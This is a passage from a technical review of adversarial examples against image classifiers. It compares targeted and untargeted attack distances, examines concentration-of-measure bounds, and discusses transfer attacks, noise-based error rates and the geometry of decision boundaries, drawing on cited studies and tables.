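For each dataset and size, they trained four architectures in four ways (normally, with adversarial training, on JPEG-compressed images, and on images cleaned by a denoising network), for a total of 192 networks. They attacked each network with a form of PGD that has no effective budget and stops at the first success, then recorded the mean squared error (MSE) at which 90% of attacks had succeeded. The MSE is the squared L2 distance divided by the number of pixel values.

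The next table gives the targeted MSE divided by the untargeted MSE for the most robust network at each size. Because MSE is a squared quantity, the square roots of these ratios are comparable to ratios of L2 distances. The last column gives the square roots for the largest images.

| Dataset and target | 64 | 128 | 256 | 400 | 400, as a ratio of L2 distances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed, average | 3.82 | 3.32 | 2.17 | 2.25 | 1.50 |
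| VegSeed, hardest | 6.25 | 4.50 | 2.97 | 3.15 | 1.77 |
| Food-30, average | 3.56 | 3.17 | 2.92 | 2.63 | 1.62 |
| Food-30, hardest | 5.46 | 5.00 | 4.15 | 4.41 | 2.10 |
| ResynthDB, average | 3.46 | 2.27 | 2.52 | 3.90 | 1.97 |
| ResynthDB, hardest | 6.46 | 3.41 | 3.71 | 6.48 | 2.55 |

Taking the square root puts an average target between 1.5 and 2 times as far away as the nearest wrong label at every size. That agrees well with the 2021 medians for CIFAR-10. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also checked every pair of source and target classes and found none for which the attack was practically impossible.

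Their further claim, that the ratio tends to shrink as images get larger, has weaker support. It holds for Food-30 with average targets and, up to 256 pixels, for VegSeed. On ResynthDB the ratio is higher at 400 pixels than at 64. They suggest this is because the perturbations there are so small that numerical noise affects the ratio. Another possible cause is that the network changes. Eleven of the twelve most robust networks had undergone adversarial training, but the one for ResynthDB at 400 pixels had not. That network combines JPEG compression with CLIP, a model pretrained on images and text, and shrinks every image to 224 by 224 pixels before classifying it.

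The researchers tuned the step size for the untargeted attack but fixed it for the targeted one, which may exaggerate the gap.

#### Whether the gap narrows depends on the measure

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues report that the difference between the targeted and untargeted MSE falls steadily as size increases on all three datasets. Multiplying each MSE by the number of pixel values and taking the square root gives the corresponding L2 distances, which do not follow the same pattern.

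| Dataset | Size | Any wrong label | Average chosen label | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 64 | 2.86 | 5.60 | 2.7 |
| VegSeed | 400 | 4.55 | 6.83 | 2.3 |
| Food-30 | 64 | 1.97 | 3.71 | 1.7 |
| Food-30 | 400 | 5.21 | 8.46 | 3.2 |
| ResynthDB | 64 | 0.93 | 1.74 | 0.8 |
| ResynthDB | 400 | 1.25 | 2.48 | 1.2 |

In L2 terms, the difference grew on two of the three datasets. Both measures are valid, but L2 adds up the change over more pixels in a larger image. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) provides a fair baseline. It proves that if every pixel becomes a block of b by b identical pixels, the L2 distance within which every possible classifier must be vulnerable grows by a factor of b, while the MSE stays the same. From 64 to 400 pixels per side, that factor is 6.25. The untargeted distances in the table grew by factors of only 1.3 to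 2.6, so the larger images were easier to attack for their size.

### Concentration of measure

The 2026 study also gives a theoretical reason to expect a small gap, based on concentration of measure. This is a property of many high-dimensional spaces in which almost every point lies close to any set that fills a large enough share of the space.

On a sphere of radius 1 in three dimensions, about 55% of the surface is in the northern hemisphere or within 0.1 of it. In 1,000 dimensions, the share is at least 99.6%, by the bound that Shafahi and colleagues use.

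Images occupy a cube rather than a sphere, since each pixel value runs from 0 to 1. For any set that fills at least half of the cube, the share of the cube further than an L2 distance ε from the set is at most

e^(−πε²)

At ε = 1 this is 4.3%, whatever the number of pixels. The set of images whose average brightness is at least 0.5 illustrates why the number of pixels doesn't matter. In an image of n random pixel values, the total brightness typically differs from n/2 by about 0.29·√n. An attacker who adds the same small amount to every pixel raises the total by √n for each unit of L2 distance. The typical distance to the set is therefore about 0.29, in any dimension. By comparison, two random colour images of 224 by 224 pixels are about 158 apart.

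This bound applies directly to untargeted attacks. If the source region fills less than half of the cube, the other regions together fill more than half, so most points in the cube have a wrong label nearby. A single target region may fill much less than half, in which case the bound doesn't apply without modification.

### The theorem for a chosen label

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues extend the argument to small regions with a standard lemma. Suppose that the target region R_t fills at least a fraction V0 of the cube, and let

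ε0 = √(ln(1/V0)/π)

The proof has two steps, apart from a negligible increase in ε0 to deal with ties.

1. The points within ε0 of R_t fill at least half of the cube. If they didn't, the remaining points would fill more than half, and all but a fraction e^(−πε0²) = V0 of the cube would be within ε0 of those remaining points. But no point of R_t is that close to them. R_t would then have to fit into a fraction smaller than V0, which contradicts the assumption.
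2. The expanded region now fills at least half of the cube, so the original bound applies to it. All but a fraction e^(−πε²) of the cube is within a further distance ε, and hence within ε0 + ε of R_t.

An untargeted attack needs only the second step, so ε0 is the extra distance needed to reach a chosen label. With V0 = 1/1000, it is √(6.91/3.14), or about 1.48. It rises slowly as the region shrinks, from 0.86 for a region that fills a tenth of the cube to 2.10 for one that fills a millionth. A sharper inequality in the paper by Shafahi and colleagues lowers the figure for a thousandth to about 1.23. The actual distance from an image of medium brightness to the brightest thousandth of all images is about 0.89, so neither figure is much too large.

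The theorem itself uses MSE. If the untargeted MSE stays at γ while the number of pixel values n grows, the untargeted distance √(nγ) grows too, and a fixed extra distance matters less and less. The ratio of targeted to untargeted MSE is then about

(1 + ε0/√(nγ))²

With γ = 0.0001 and V0 = 1/1000, this falls from 5.5 for colour images of 64 by 64 pixels to 1.5 at 400 by 400. (The published bound doubles the second term in the brackets, which makes no difference in the limit.)

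This is a ratio between two guarantees, and the actual distances may not follow it. The second step guarantees only that a wrong label lies within ε. If the nearest wrong label is much closer, the gap can be much larger than ε0, as seems to happen in the experiments. If all classes had regions of equal volume, ε0 would be 0.93 for VegSeed, 1.04 for Food-30 and 0.86 for ResynthDB, while the measured L2 differences at 400 pixels are 2.3, 3.2 and 1.2.

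The argument is also not useful for L∞, because the inequality on the cube has the same constants there and an extra distance of 1.23 is more than the full range of a pixel.

### Why the theorem does not cover real images

Up to this point the argument is about random points in the cube, nearly all of which look like static. To apply it to photographs, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues assume that no class is too densely packed. Let U be the highest density of the source class, relative to spreading it evenly over the cube. The probability that an image of that class is further than ε0 + ε from the target region is then at most

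U·e^(−πε²)

The theorem is informative only if U is not huge. A class that occupies a fraction v of the cube has a U of at least 1/v, so image classes must take up a reasonable share of the cube.

The same paper shows that the volumes shrink faster than exponentially with the number of dimensions, n. For each class, it measures the volume of the smallest box that contains the images and is aligned with the directions in which they vary most. This required more images than dimensions, so the paper used image sizes of 32 to 96 pixels and produced at least 30,000 images per class with flips, crops and similar changes. If the volume, written as e^(−λn), shrank only exponentially, λ would stay constant, but it rose with n.

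| Dataset | Average λ at 32 pixels | Average λ at 96 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 0.80 | 2.91 |
| Food-30 | 0.82 | 2.27 |
| ResynthDB | 1.28 | 2.70 |

A VegSeed class at 96 pixels therefore fits into about e^(−80,000) of the cube, which makes U at least e^(80,000). The bound is informative only if the MSE exceeds λ/π, or 0.93. The largest possible MSE is 1, and real attacks need between 0.000001 and 0.0001. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues acknowledge that the untargeted bound becomes meaningless at these values, and the targeted bound has the same factor U. The volumes are rough estimates, because the extra images are altered copies of a few hundred originals, but λ would have to be thousands of times smaller for the bound to be informative about real attacks.

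The other assumption, that every decision region fills at least V0 of the cube, is doubtful for the same reason. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues defend it by arguing that an accurate classifier must give each class a fair share of the space, and that the average share is 1/m. But if a class's images fit into e^(−80,000) of the cube, a classifier can label them all correctly with a region hardly larger than that and assign nearly all the static to some other class. An average share of 1/m doesn't prevent this. V0 would then shrink exponentially with n, and the extra MSE would not vanish.

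Shafahi and colleagues had already named densely packed classes as a way to avoid their untargeted theorem. They point out that adding a little random noise to every pixel before the attack spreads a class out. This makes the density finite but not small. With noise of up to 0.1 in either direction, U can still be as high as 5ⁿ, and the bound requires an MSE above 0.51.

Shafahi and colleagues also compared digits enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels with CIFAR-10 images, which have almost the same number of pixel values. The CIFAR-10 classifier was far easier to attack, with or without adversarial training. They conclude that the complexity of the images matters more than their dimension.

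The theorem doesn't explain the modest gaps that researchers measure. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is the geometry of the space, the distribution of real images or how neural networks work.

### Some labels are much harder to reach

An average over targets can hide large differences between them. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) uses CLIP to build targeted perturbations, then tests them on other networks. On a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, the attack produced the label "bicycle" 95.3% of the time and "road" only 14.6% of the time. On four more networks, "bicycle" succeeded at least 85% of the time and "road" at most 26.5%. The paper attributes the difference to networks recognizing some classes by features such as colour or broad patterns of light and dark, which a small perturbation can't easily imitate. These are success rates for transferred attacks,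 so they don't show how far away "road" is for an attacker with full access to the network.

### How often an attack reaches the label at all

An attacker who sees only the predicted label must first find a direction that leads to the target region. Most directions that change every pixel value by the same amount miss it (see the section on chosen labels). Even when Yuan and colleagues based the direction on an image from the target class, only 10% of the directions reached that class on ImageNet.

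Trying many directions helps if they differ enough. With 200 varied directions based on target-class images, at least one reached the target in 98% of trials on CIFAR-10, 50% on CIFAR-100 and 55% on ImageNet.

Another test seems to contradict the low rate on ImageNet. It checked only one point along each direction, yet that point received the target label 47% of the time, compared with 10% for a scan of 200 points. The scan clipped pixel values to the valid range, but the formula for the single point does not, so many of the successful points may not have been valid images.

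The success rates of the full attack, GuidedRay, show the combined effect of these difficulties. The table gives these rates within 5,000 queries under L∞ budgets. The targeted attacks use one image from the target class.

| Images | Any wrong label | Chosen label |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 56.6% at 0.01 | 81.0% at 0.03 |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.8% at 0.01 | 30.4% at 0.03 |
| ImageNet | 93.9% at 0.03 | 40.2% at 0.2 |

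On ImageNet, the targeted attack had nearly seven times the budget of the untargeted one but succeeded less than half as often. The success rate of RayS, an older method that doesn't use an image from the target class, fell from 93.4% to zero. Much of the difference comes from the difficulty of searching rather than from distance. When Yuan and colleagues gave GuidedRay 30 images from the target class instead of one, its success rate on ImageNet rose from 40.2% to 77.4%, with the same network and budget.

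Distance probably matters more on defended networks. GuidedRay reached the chosen label for only 5.7% of images at a budget of 0.03 on CIFAR-10 networks with adversarial training. Pintor and colleagues had full access to similar networks and found median distances to a chosen label of 0.037 to 0.063, so even their much stronger attacks could not reach most chosen labels at 0.03.

*Opportunistic Target Selection* (2026) tests another use of targets, in which an attack commits early to one label to save queries. This made no significant difference on two ImageNet networks with adversarial training. With or without a target, SimBA succeeded on 22–28% of images and Square Attack on 56–70%. On the larger network, every version of the attacks failed on nearly the same images. For most images, an attack either succeeded within 100 steps or never did, so a better choice of direction could have helped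 with only a few. The test used only 50 images, so it could easily have missed a small effect.

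## What the nearest point leaves out: the depth, size and shape of the region

The untargeted distance d_u(x) measures how far x is from the nearest point of the adversarial region but gives little information about the rest of the region. Suppose that two classifiers both label x correctly and both have d_u(x) = 0.5. In one, everything beyond a flat boundary has a wrong label. In the other, the only wrong labels are in a ball of radius 0.01. Random noise will often fool the first classifier and almost never the second. An attacker who goes 0.03 past the nearest adversarial point still fools the first classifier but passes through the ball in the second.

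### How firmly the wrong label holds

The wrong label has no lead at a minimum-norm example. In the three-class example, any step to the left from (0.5, 0) restores label A. Carlini and Wagner's constant κ pushes an attack deeper into the target region by requiring the target to lead every other class by κ.

With κ = 1, the nearest point for target B moves from (0.5, 0) to (1, 0), and the L2 distance rises from 0.5 to 1. For target C, it moves from (0.5, 1.5) to (0.5, 2.5), and the distance rises from 1.58 to 2.55. The same lead requires almost twice as much extra distance for C because C has to lead two classes at once.

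A lead is measured in units of score, so it is hard to compare between networks. Carlini and Wagner found that the absolute values of an ordinary network's scores added up to 5.8 on average. The total was 482 for a network trained with defensive distillation, a defence that trains a second network on the softened probabilities of a first. A lead of 20 is therefore large for the ordinary network but small for the distilled one.

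Depth can also be measured by how much an example can be disturbed and still fool the network. *Decision Boundary Analysis of Adversarial Examples* (He, Li and Song, 2018) tests this with region classification, a defence that labels 100 slightly altered copies of an input and takes a majority vote. It compares minimum-norm examples with those from its own attack, OptMargin, which must fool the network on the example itself and on 19 shifted copies. The table shows the paper's distances, converted to L2, for ordinarily trained networks.

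| Images | Attack | Average L2 distance | Labelled correctly after a vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | minimum-norm | 2.0 | 95% |
| MNIST | OptMargin | 4.4 | 1% |
| MNIST | κ = 40 | 6.0 | not tested |
| CIFAR-10 | minimum-norm | 0.18 | 71% |
| CIFAR-10 | OptMargin | 0.25 | 5% |
| CIFAR-10 | κ = 40 | 0.62 | not tested |

If the boundary were flat, about half the copies of a minimum-norm example would fall on each side, and the vote would be close to a coin toss. The vote restored the correct label much more often than that, which suggests that the region with the wrong label is often narrower than a half-space around the nearest point. The minimum distance therefore understates how far an attacker must move the input to defeat this defence. On CIFAR-10 the attacker needed only another 0.07, but on MNIST the required distance more than doubled.

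### Transfer to another model

An attacker who cannot inspect a network can train a substitute, attack that, and use the result on the original. An example that barely fools the substitute may fail on the original because their boundaries differ slightly. If the border between A and B is at x1 = 0.5 for the substitute but 0.6 for the original, the original would still label (0.5, 0) as A. An example made with κ = 0.2 would reach (0.6, 0) and just succeed.

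Carlini and Wagner tested how κ affects transfer between two MNIST networks, each trained on half of the data. The share of examples that transferred rose steadily from κ = 0 and levelled off near 100% at about κ = 20. When the second network used defensive distillation, transfer reached 100% only at κ = 40.

In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) measured the gap between two networks' decision boundaries. Starting from MNIST digits and moving in an adversarial direction, they reached one network's boundary after an average L2 distance of 1.64. The second network's boundary was on average 0.32 nearer or further, or 0.63 if that network had undergone adversarial training. Moving a fifth further than the minimum distance is therefore enough to cover the average gap between two undefended networks. Transfer is not inevitable, though, as they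 also built a variant of MNIST on which adversarial examples did not transfer between linear and quadratic models.

The direction of the perturbation matters as well as its length. Suppose a substitute model and the attacked model both have flat boundaries, and the directions from the input to the nearest point on each differ by an angle θ. A step along the substitute's direction then moves the input towards the attacked model's boundary by only cos θ times the step's length. At 60 degrees, the attacker has to move the input twice the attacked model's minimum distance to reach its boundary.

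Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, identify this alignment as one of three factors in transfer. The second is how steeply the attacked model's loss changes with its input. The third is how much the substitute's loss varies from one training set to another, since an attack on a highly variable substitute can exploit a weakness that no other model shares. In their tests on classifiers for digits, Android malware and faces, attacks typically transferred better from simpler substitutes.

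For transfer attacks, Demontis and colleagues use the maximum-confidence objective from Biggio and colleagues' 2013 attack, which pushes the score as far as possible towards the wrong label within a fixed budget, rather than minimizing the perturbation. The most confident mistake normally uses the whole budget. We can tell from the minimum distance whether a mistake exists within that budget, but not how confident it can become.

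According to *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020), Yanpei Liu and colleagues found in 2017 that untargeted examples for large image networks transfer easily to other models, while targeted ones rarely keep their target label. The geometry makes this likely, because a targeted example transfers only if the second model also scores the chosen class above every other class.

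### How often random noise causes an error

For a flat boundary at L2 distance d, the minimum distance determines the error rate under random noise. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate. Along any single direction, including the one that leads straight to the boundary, the noise also has standard deviation σ. An error occurs if the noise moves the input further than d in that direction, which has probability

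μ = Φ(−d/σ), or equivalently d = −σ·Φ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, give the example of a 1% error rate at σ = 0.1. Since Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, the boundary is 0.23 away. The number of dimensions n does not appear in the formula, but the typical length of the noise is σ·√n. For a CIFAR-10 image, with 3,072 pixel values, that is 5.54. A network that withstands 99% of random changes of this size can still fail after a chosen change 24 times smaller.

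With several classes and linear scores, the formula becomes two bounds. The untargeted region contains the half-space beyond the nearest surface, so noise causes an error with probability at least Φ(−d_u/σ). The region of a target t is convex, so it lies inside the half-space that starts at its nearest point, and noise moves the input into it with probability at most Φ(−d_t/σ).

In the three-class example with σ = 1, noise added to (0, 0) produces a wrong label about 32% of the time, just above the bound of 31%. It produces label C only 1.9% of the time, a third of the 5.7% bound, because the region of C is a wedge. The untargeted bound can also be loose. If ten perpendicular surfaces lay at a distance of 0.23, noise with σ = 0.1 would cause errors 9.6% of the time, compared with 1% for a single surface, although d_u would be the same.

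Ford and colleagues checked the formula on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each test image, they found the noise level that caused a 1% error rate and used an attack to estimate the distance to the nearest error. Most images came close to the flat-boundary prediction. The adversarially trained network departed from it most, with nearest errors further away than its error rate under noise implied.

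The prediction can fail badly for a single image. For one panda photograph, noise with σ = 0.08 produced the label "miniature poodle" 0.1% of the time, which implies a distance of 0.246 if the boundary is flat. A targeted attack found an error at 0.189, but an untargeted attack found the label "indri" (a kind of lemur) at only 0.024. With a flat boundary that close, about 38% of the noisy copies would have been labeled "indri". Ford and colleagues report no noise errors for this picture other than the poodle ones, so the indri region is probably far narrower than a half-space.

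If noise causes errors with probability μ below one half, at least half of the noisy copies of an image lie within −σ·Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error, whatever the shape of the error region. This result, a form of concentration of measure, applies only to the noisy copies, and no theorem ties the clean image's distance from the nearest error to its error rate in noise. A half-space attains the bound exactly, so for a given error rate it is the shape that keeps noisy copies furthest from errors. The networks that Ford and colleagues tested were already close to this bound, so errors could not be much further from the noisy images unless the networks also made fewer errors in noise.

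### How far a random direction has to go

Noise rarely causes an error because a random direction in a high-dimensional space is nearly parallel to any given flat boundary. Let w be the unit vector that points straight at a boundary at distance d, and let u be a random unit vector. Moving the input a distance r along u brings it r(u·w) closer to the boundary, so it crosses after a distance of d/(u·w). The squares of u's n components sum to 1, so u·w is typically about 1/√n in size. The input must therefore move about √n times the minimum distance to cross in a random direction. With d = 0.23, this distance is about 13 for a CIFAR-10 image. For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the factor √n is 388.

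A 2016 paper by Fawzi and colleagues generalized this to an attacker who can choose the best perturbation within a random m-dimensional subspace. The distance is then about √(n/m) times the minimum. If m is 1% of n, the factor is 10, so an attacker who controls a small random part of the input space may still need only a small change.

They proved the same scaling for curved boundaries that do not bend too sharply, and found in experiments that it closely matched deep networks. They measured curvature by the largest ball that touches the boundary and stays on one side of it. For a single random direction, the theorem requires this ball to have a radius of at least 5·n·d. With n = 3,072 and d = 0.23, that is about 3,500, while the longest diagonal of the cube of valid images is 55. Few real boundaries are likely to meet that condition, so the experiments support the scaling better than the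 theorem does.

### How many directions lead into the region

Tramèr and colleagues looked for many mutually perpendicular perturbations that each cause an error. They proved that for a flat boundary and a budget of ε, there can be at most (ε/d)² of them, rounded down and capped at n. In the three-class example, d is 0.5 and a budget of 0.71 allows two perturbations, (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5). Both reach the border between A and B.

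With an L2 budget of 5 on MNIST, a search found an average of 44 perpendicular perturbations that fooled one fully connected network, and 25 of these also fooled a second one. Random mixtures of these perturbations fooled the first network 99% of the time and the second 89% of the time. For two convolutional networks, an average of only 15 perturbations fooled the first, and 2 of these also fooled the second.

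The often-quoted figure of 25 dimensions therefore depends on the budget. For a flat boundary, doubling ε would quadruple the count, and an ε of 5 already exceeds the distance of 2.83 between the closest 4 and 9 in MNIST. The figure does not mean that the model has 25 separate weaknesses, since one flat boundary can account for every direction. Paiton and colleagues also object that Tramèr and colleagues clipped pixel values to the valid range, which changes the angles between perturbations. When Paiton and colleagues repeated the procedure on 100 images, no two clipped perturbations were exactly perpendicular.

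Warren He and colleagues measured the distance from each input to the decision boundary in 1,000 random directions on CIFAR-10 and 1,568 on MNIST. From a minimum-norm example, most directions soon led back to the original class. Unaltered digits were farther from the boundary and had a wider variety of neighbouring classes. A classifier trained on these measurements distinguished OptMargin examples from unaltered images with 90.4% accuracy, so even examples that survive a vote among predictions at nearby points have unusual surroundings. Paiton and colleagues found the same clipping problem in the MNIST measurements.

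Their own search for 50 perpendicular directions around each of 100 CIFAR-10 images avoids this problem, because it requires the perturbations to be perpendicular and the perturbed images to stay in the valid range. It first finds the nearest point with a wrong label, then the nearest one in a perpendicular direction, and so on. This is a stricter test than counting perturbations that all lean towards the same boundary. If the boundary were a single flat surface, the second direction would run parallel to it and never cross it. In the three-class example, the first direction reaches B at a distance of 0.5, and the second reaches C at a distance of 2.

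The table converts their accuracy figures into the share of correctly classified images that become misclassified within the L2 budget along the first, second and tenth directions.

| Images | Training | Budget | First | Second | Tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ordinary | 0.1 | 46% | 34% | 12% |
| CIFAR-10 | ordinary | 0.25 | 98% | 95% | 89% |
| CIFAR-10 | adversarial | 0.5 | 28% | 7% | 4% |
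| CIFAR-10 | adversarial | 1 | 60% | 40% | 19% |
| CIFAR-10 | adversarial | 2 | 97% | 94% | 81% |
| MNIST | ordinary | 2 | 98% | 81% | 5% |

The second and last rows have the same share of images with a first adversarial direction, but very different shares with a tenth. Minimum distance would not show this difference. The search often found few directions on MNIST, so the last figure may not cover every image. A defence that blocked only the nearest direction would barely help the ordinary CIFAR-10 network at a budget of 0.25, since 95% of images have a second direction.

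Paiton and colleagues then measured the distance to the boundary along 100 random directions within each subspace, adding one dimension at a time. The distance grew smoothly and ever more slowly, mostly in the first few dimensions. They conclude that wrong labels fill large continuous regions near an image rather than isolated pockets. But they left out directions in which the boundary lay outside the valid pixel range, up to 60% of them for the ordinary network. The omitted distances are probably longer than average, so the distance may grow faster than reported.

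These results seem to conflict with the nearly flat boundaries that Ford and colleagues inferred from noise. Paiton and colleagues' curvature measurements may explain why, since the boundary bends much more within the subspaces they found than within random ones. Noise mostly moves inputs in the thousands of directions where the boundary is almost flat, so tests with noise mostly miss the curvature in the few directions that attacks find.

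### How large the boundary is

Burfitt and colleagues measure the size of the decision boundary. All points within a small distance ε of a surface form a layer whose volume is about 2ε times the surface's area, so they use the share of random points that lie within ε of the boundary as a measure of its area. They sample 100,000 points and use the fast gradient sign method to check whether the label changes within ε of each point. They use values of ε from 0.0003 to 0.003, and sample mainly around the training images and around boundary points between pairs of training images from different classes.

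On three image datasets, they trained networks with different rates of dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. For convolutional networks, the boundary near the training images was usually smallest at or just below the dropout rate with the best test accuracy. On CIFAR-10, for example, it was smallest at rates of 0.2 to 0.3, and accuracy levelled off from 0.3. The boundary between classes tended to grow with dropout. Fully connected networks showed no consistent pattern, so the results do not support a general rule that a smaller boundary means higher accuracy.

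The attack measures distance in L∞, but the volume formula uses L2 distances. Burfitt and colleagues argue that for a random flat boundary in many dimensions, the L2 distance is the L∞ distance times a nearly constant factor, which they give as about 0.8. This cannot be right, because an L2 distance is never smaller than the corresponding L∞ distance. The dual-norm formula gives a factor of about √(2n/π), where n is the number of input dimensions, or about 44 for CIFAR-10. The error does not affect their comparisons between networks with inputs of the same size.

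A large boundary does not imply a large adversarial region. A thin sheet of wrongly labelled inputs has a boundary on each side but almost no volume, while a half-space has a boundary on only one side and unlimited volume. The boundary's area also does not show how far the boundary is from any particular image. Burfitt and colleagues relate this area to accuracy on ordinary images but do not test whether it predicts resistance to attack.

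### The case for keeping the minimum distance

Unlike these measures, the minimum distance guarantees that no smaller perturbation is adversarial. An error rate of one in a million under noise does not rule out a smaller adversarial perturbation, because attackers do not choose directions at random. The minimum distance also requires fewer choices. A noise test depends on σ, a count of directions depends on the budget, and a boundary volume depends on where the researcher samples.

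Where the boundary is nearly flat, we can also estimate much of the missing information from the minimum distance. A minimum distance of 0.23 for a CIFAR-10 image implies a 1% error rate at σ = 0.1, a typical distance of about 13 in a random direction, and at most four perpendicular perturbations within a budget of 0.5. Measurements that differ from such predictions show that the boundary is not flat, as they did for the untargeted attack on the panda photograph.

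Noise tests can also expose a faulty distance estimate. They need no gradients, so a defence cannot pass them by masking gradients. Ford and colleagues found that error rates under noise distinguished defences that worked from those that had only disabled the attack. If a defended network appears to have a large minimum distance but makes as many errors in noise as an undefended one, the attack has probably missed closer adversarial examples.
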